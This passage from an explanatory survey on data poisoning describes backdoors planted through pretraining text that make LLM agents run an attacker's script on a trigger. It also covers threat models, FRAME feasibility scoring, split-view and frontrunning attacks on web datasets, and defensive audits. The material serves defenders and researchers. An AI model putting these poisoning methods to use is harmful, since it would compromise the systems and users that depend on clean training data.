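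Further training on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, and they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a finished assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues took up that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned only the initial training text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. Their attacker knew nothing about the model or the clean data.

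With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the result depended heavily on the trigger and the size of the model:

| Parameters | Folder path containing a company's name | Rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The poisoned agents almost never issued this command on harmless prompts.

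Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment doesn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant. It does suggest that 250 documents may not be enough for every purpose. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

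The wording of the poison also mattered. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as software change notes, left a much stronger backdoor than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Hu and colleagues had another language model write these documents on thousands of computing topics. The attack therefore drew on knowledge of how models learn and where the agent would be used, since the path trigger works only on machines that have such folders, but it did not require looking at the victim's dataset.

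Optimisation may still help an attacker hide a backdoor. Anyone who knows what to look for can find documents that state the trigger and the command. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who used gradients to craft training text that teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt without containing either.

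## What defenders should assume about attackers

A defender preparing for poisoning needs a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Automated search makes some attackers more plausible than before, such as an outsider who has never looked at the data, but the attacker still needs a way to get an example into the training set.

### Four costs of an attack

An attacker needs expertise in the data, access to similar data, computing power and a way to insert examples. Automation affects each of these costs differently:

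| Cost | Effect of automated search | What else can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the data | Falls sharply, although an attacker who wants a specific error still has to name it | Simple rules and fixed triggers |
| Access to similar data | Stays the same | Public datasets and pretrained models |
| Computation | Rises, because the program has to train or simulate models | Faster approximations |
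| Ability to insert examples | Stays the same, although the attacker may need fewer examples | Victims who train on web pages or user submissions |

Relabelling 7s as 1s by hand takes hardly any computing power, but Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that effective and stealthy attacks require computationally intensive optimisation, which may not scale to large models. Defenders shouldn't rely on this obstacle for protection, because shortcuts such as gradient matching have already greatly reduced the computation needed.

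Search can also reduce the number of examples an attacker has to insert. In one test on digits, the model-targeted attack needed about a quarter as many as label flipping. But the attacker must still be able to insert some examples.

### Attacker knowledge in the NIST taxonomy

In the official US taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the victim's system. For attacks that cause general errors, they associate each level of knowledge with a different method:

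| Attacker | Knowledge | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the training data, architecture and training settings | Bilevel optimisation |
| Gray-box | Part of the system, often the features, plus data from the same distribution | Poison crafted on a surrogate |
| Black-box | Little or nothing, though the attacker may be able to query the model | Label flips, perhaps in large numbers |

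The methods are not strictly tied to these levels of access. Vassilev and colleagues say only that bilevel attacks "may require" white-box access, and a gray-box attacker can run the same search on a surrogate model. Vassilev and colleagues also describe the 2008 attack on SpamBayes as white-box, although its dictionary version used none of the victim's mail.

This classification groups attackers by what they know about the victim's system, not by whether they study the dataset. Someone who picks look-alike classes by eye and someone who runs a program on the same images have the same knowledge, so they belong in the same row.

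Vassilev and colleagues list what the attacker can do separately from what the attacker knows. A malware author who knows everything about a detector may still only be able to submit files, while antivirus programs assign the labels. This attacker has white-box knowledge but limited control over the data, which is why they call clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model.

### How FRAME scores feasibility

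*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a way to rank attacks by how much a particular organisation should worry about them, which a taxonomy does not do. A system's owner picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. Some questions ask how easily that attacker could alter the training data, influence labels or find a similar dataset. A program converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1.

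Each attack depends on some of 18 feasibility factors. If $M(a)$ is the set of factors relevant to attack $a$, and $s_f$ is the score for factor $f$, the basic feasibility score is

$$F(a) = \prod_{f \in M(a)} s_f$$

Suppose a review site scores 0.75 for ease of inserting data, 0.75 for ease of finding similar data and 0.25 for ease of changing labels. An attack that needs all three has a score of $0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.14$. A clean-label attack, which doesn't need to change labels, has a score of about 0.56. Because the scores are multiplied, attacks with fewer requirements generally score higher, and one impossible requirement reduces the score to zero.

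The program then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack scores 0 and the most feasible scores 1. If the review site's hardest attack had a basic score of 0.01 and the clean-label attack was the easiest, the three attacks would score about 0, 0.66 and 1. The hardest attack scores 0 even though it is possible. Because each score depends on the other attacks against the same system, the scale is better for ranking those attacks than for comparing systems.

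Finally, the program multiplies feasibility by a success rate from published experiments and by an impact score. The printed impact formula is a product of (1 − severity) terms, so it falls as severity rises. Shapira and colleagues say impact should rise with severity, so they presumably meant to subtract the product from 1.

FRAME covers two of the attacker's four requirements well: access to data and the ability to insert examples. Shapira and colleagues say they evaluate the attacker's skills and resources, but none of the 18 factors measures expertise in the data or computing power. It is reasonable to leave out expertise, since an attacker can replace it with a program. The lack of a factor for computing power is harder to justify, because an attack that takes four hours could get the same feasibility score as one that takes 500 days.

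The success rates are another weakness. A language model extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 of its records found an average accuracy score of 0.8. Only 4% of the records concern availability attacks. Published success rates also depend heavily on experimental conditions, as Schwarzschild and colleagues showed by changing them one at a time.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. The owners generally agreed with its rankings, and three experts gave it an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But the experts saw FRAME's results before rating them and agreed on their answers as a group, so this is weak evidence that they would have reached the same rankings independently. On one of the systems, which ranks product reviews, the assumed attacker could submit reviews, yet none of FRAME's five highest-ranked attacks involved poisoning the training data.

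### Getting examples into web-scale datasets

Most poisoning research assumes the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a relatively unskilled attacker with little money could gain that ability.

Split-view poisoning works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs the addresses of images with captions, and anyone who trains on it has to download the images. The images can change after the maintainers compile the list. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and serve different images from the old addresses.

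In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten datasets and ranked the ones for sale by images per dollar. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

The buyer of a domain can replace its images but not their captions, which are stored in the published list. However, the buyer can choose domains whose images have useful captions. Putting a picture of a dog behind the caption "cat" creates the same false pair as relabelling a picture of a dog as "cat". A program can search the captions, so choosing the domains doesn't require a person to look through the dataset.

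The second method, frontrunning, works on datasets made from periodic copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the official copying process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach an article, and edit the page just before. The editors may restore the live article, but the bad text stays in the copy used for training.

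Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now follow their recommendation to publish a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. If an image has changed, its code won't match the published one. They also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. They notified Wikipedia about frontrunning and suggested copying pages in random order, or waiting long enough for trusted editors to undo bad changes.

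Hashes reject harmless changes, such as resizing an image, and can't detect poison that was already there when the maintainers compiled the list. An attacker who plants images earlier has to guess which sites the maintainers will use, but anyone who publishes widely can do this.

With $1,000, an attacker could buy far less than the 20% or more of the data used in some experiments on general damage, so an attacker with that budget should not expect to ruin a model by these methods. Targeted attacks and backdoors are more realistic, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks on such image datasets often need only 0.01% of the data, although at least one of those attacks assumed that the attacker also controlled the captions.

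### Should defenders assume a fully informed attacker?

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. They say the main reason to study these attacks is to test systems and defences against the worst case. If a system can withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, its owner doesn't need to guess what a real attacker knows.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that defenders should not rely mainly on a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it, though it may offer some extra protection. An attacker who knows which filter the victim uses can account for it when optimising the attack.

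Research on evasion attacks gives this argument some support. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks bypassed ten methods for detecting disguised inputs, and another in which attacks tailored to 13 defences bypassed them. According to Cinà and colleagues, few researchers have tested poisoning defences this way. For instance, the detectors that caught nearly all the BetaPoisoning examples were tested against an attacker who did not try to avoid them.

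An experiment that gives the attacker full knowledge may still not show the worst case, because the search may miss the best attack. Only a certified limit on the damage can rule out attacks that would exceed it.

The strongest objections concern the attacker's access. Cinà and colleagues criticise studies in which the attacker can change the entire training set, because a real attacker probably controls only a few examples. Shapira and colleagues object that most evaluations measure technical robustness and overlook whether an attacker could carry out the attack on a deployed system.

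The evidence behind worst-case results is also narrow, since several of the experiments used no more than a few hundred training examples. Goldblum and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field lacked controlled comparisons. Research concentrates on images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years and focused mostly on computer vision, and 56% of the publications in FRAME's dataset are in the same field.

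Preparing for an unlikely attack can also leave less protection against a likely one. Cinà and colleagues observe that most defences work against only one kind of attack. Some also reduce accuracy. For example, differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. This can protect against targeted poisoning, but the model may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

The documented cases suggest that real attackers use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues list three:

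- Users of Twitter corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016.
- Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family so that VirusTotal would misclassify it.

All three systems kept learning from new submissions, and none of the accounts mentions bilevel search. Attackers who tried to get past a commercial phishing detector also preferred simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring images, over optimisation. These cases can't show how common sophisticated poisoning is, because a successful targeted attack may never be discovered.

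The case for assuming the worst is mainly about what attackers know, and the objections are mainly about what they can change, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cinà and colleagues hold both views. A defender can assume that the attacker knows the data, the learning algorithm and the defences, but can insert only as many examples and control labels only as much as the system allows.

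For public datasets, it is reasonable to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the data. The attacker that Carlini and colleagues describe has no inside information, but can use the published list of addresses to download the same images as the victim. The objection that such access is unrealistic therefore largely does not apply to public datasets.

Deciding what to assume about attackers is harder when a system is private and its features are secret. Attacks on the Drebin malware detector almost always failed when the attacker knew few of its features, so planning for a fully informed attacker would greatly overestimate the threat from a poorly informed one. But the detector's owner could not rely on noticing when an attacker learned the remaining features.

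Some defences avoid this problem because they depend on the number of poisoned examples, not on the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues describe one that splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. Suppose 100 such models vote on an input, and 70 choose the right class while 30 choose a wrong one. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so an attacker has to insert at least 20 to produce a tie, however much they know. However, each model learns from only 1% of the data, so it may be less accurate.

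### Monitoring, protecting and auditing the data

A defender who monitors only classes that look alike can miss serious damage. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, relabelling airplanes as birds did about as much harm as relabelling dogs as cats. For a ten-class model, the defender can monitor recall for each class instead of setting an alarm for each of the 90 possible pairs of true and wrong class. A large drop in recall for any class shows that something is wrong, and the confusion matrix then shows which wrong classes the model predicted. People who check labels should still spend more time on look-alike classes, without ignoring the others.

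Recall will not reveal a targeted attack on a single input or a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, so defenders need ordinary security measures as well. Cinà and colleagues' suggestions include:

- Let only trusted people change or approve training data.
- Collect data at different times and from different places, so that one source has less influence.
- Record who submitted or changed each example.

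Records of who supplied the training data are especially useful after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces an error in a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. A defender who also knows who supplied those examples can remove that person's other submissions.

Keeping the training set private gives little protection if similar data is public. Against Drebin, an attacker with a sample of similar apps did only slightly worse than one with an equally large sample of the victim's training data. FRAME's questionnaire sensibly separates access to the exact dataset from access to a similar one. A defender who protects only the exact dataset should assume that attackers can test their poisoning on similar data first.

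Defenders can also run the search themselves. They already have the data, the model and the training procedure, so they can test a fully informed attacker without having to imagine how that person got access. A useful audit might go like this:

1. Use records of past submissions to estimate how many examples one person could insert and whether they could choose the labels.
2. Make an isolated copy of the training process, including any filters.
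3. Search for poison that causes general damage, starting from several different points.
4. Search separately for the specific errors that would do the most harm.
5. Try random label flips and a fixed trigger with the same number of examples.
6. Retrain the model fully each time, and check every class as well as the chosen targets and triggers.
7. Repeat the search with only public data, then test the resulting poison on the real system.

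The last step measures how much protection comes from keeping the training set secret. If poison made from public data does nearly as much damage as poison made from the real training set, secrecy provides little protection.

Defenders can also use automated search to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Cinà and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, a program that searches for a change to images that makes a model mistake one class for another. In a clean model, the change it finds is usually scattered over much of the image. If a small patch is enough, someone may have planted it as a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such methods generally assume a fixed trigger, so they may miss one that moves or varies from image to image.

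If an audit finds a damaging attack, the defender knows the system has a weakness and can add a defence, then run the search again. If it finds nothing, a search with a different starting point or a better method might still find an attack. The result also applies only to the data and model tested, so a system that retrains on new submissions every week needs regular audits.
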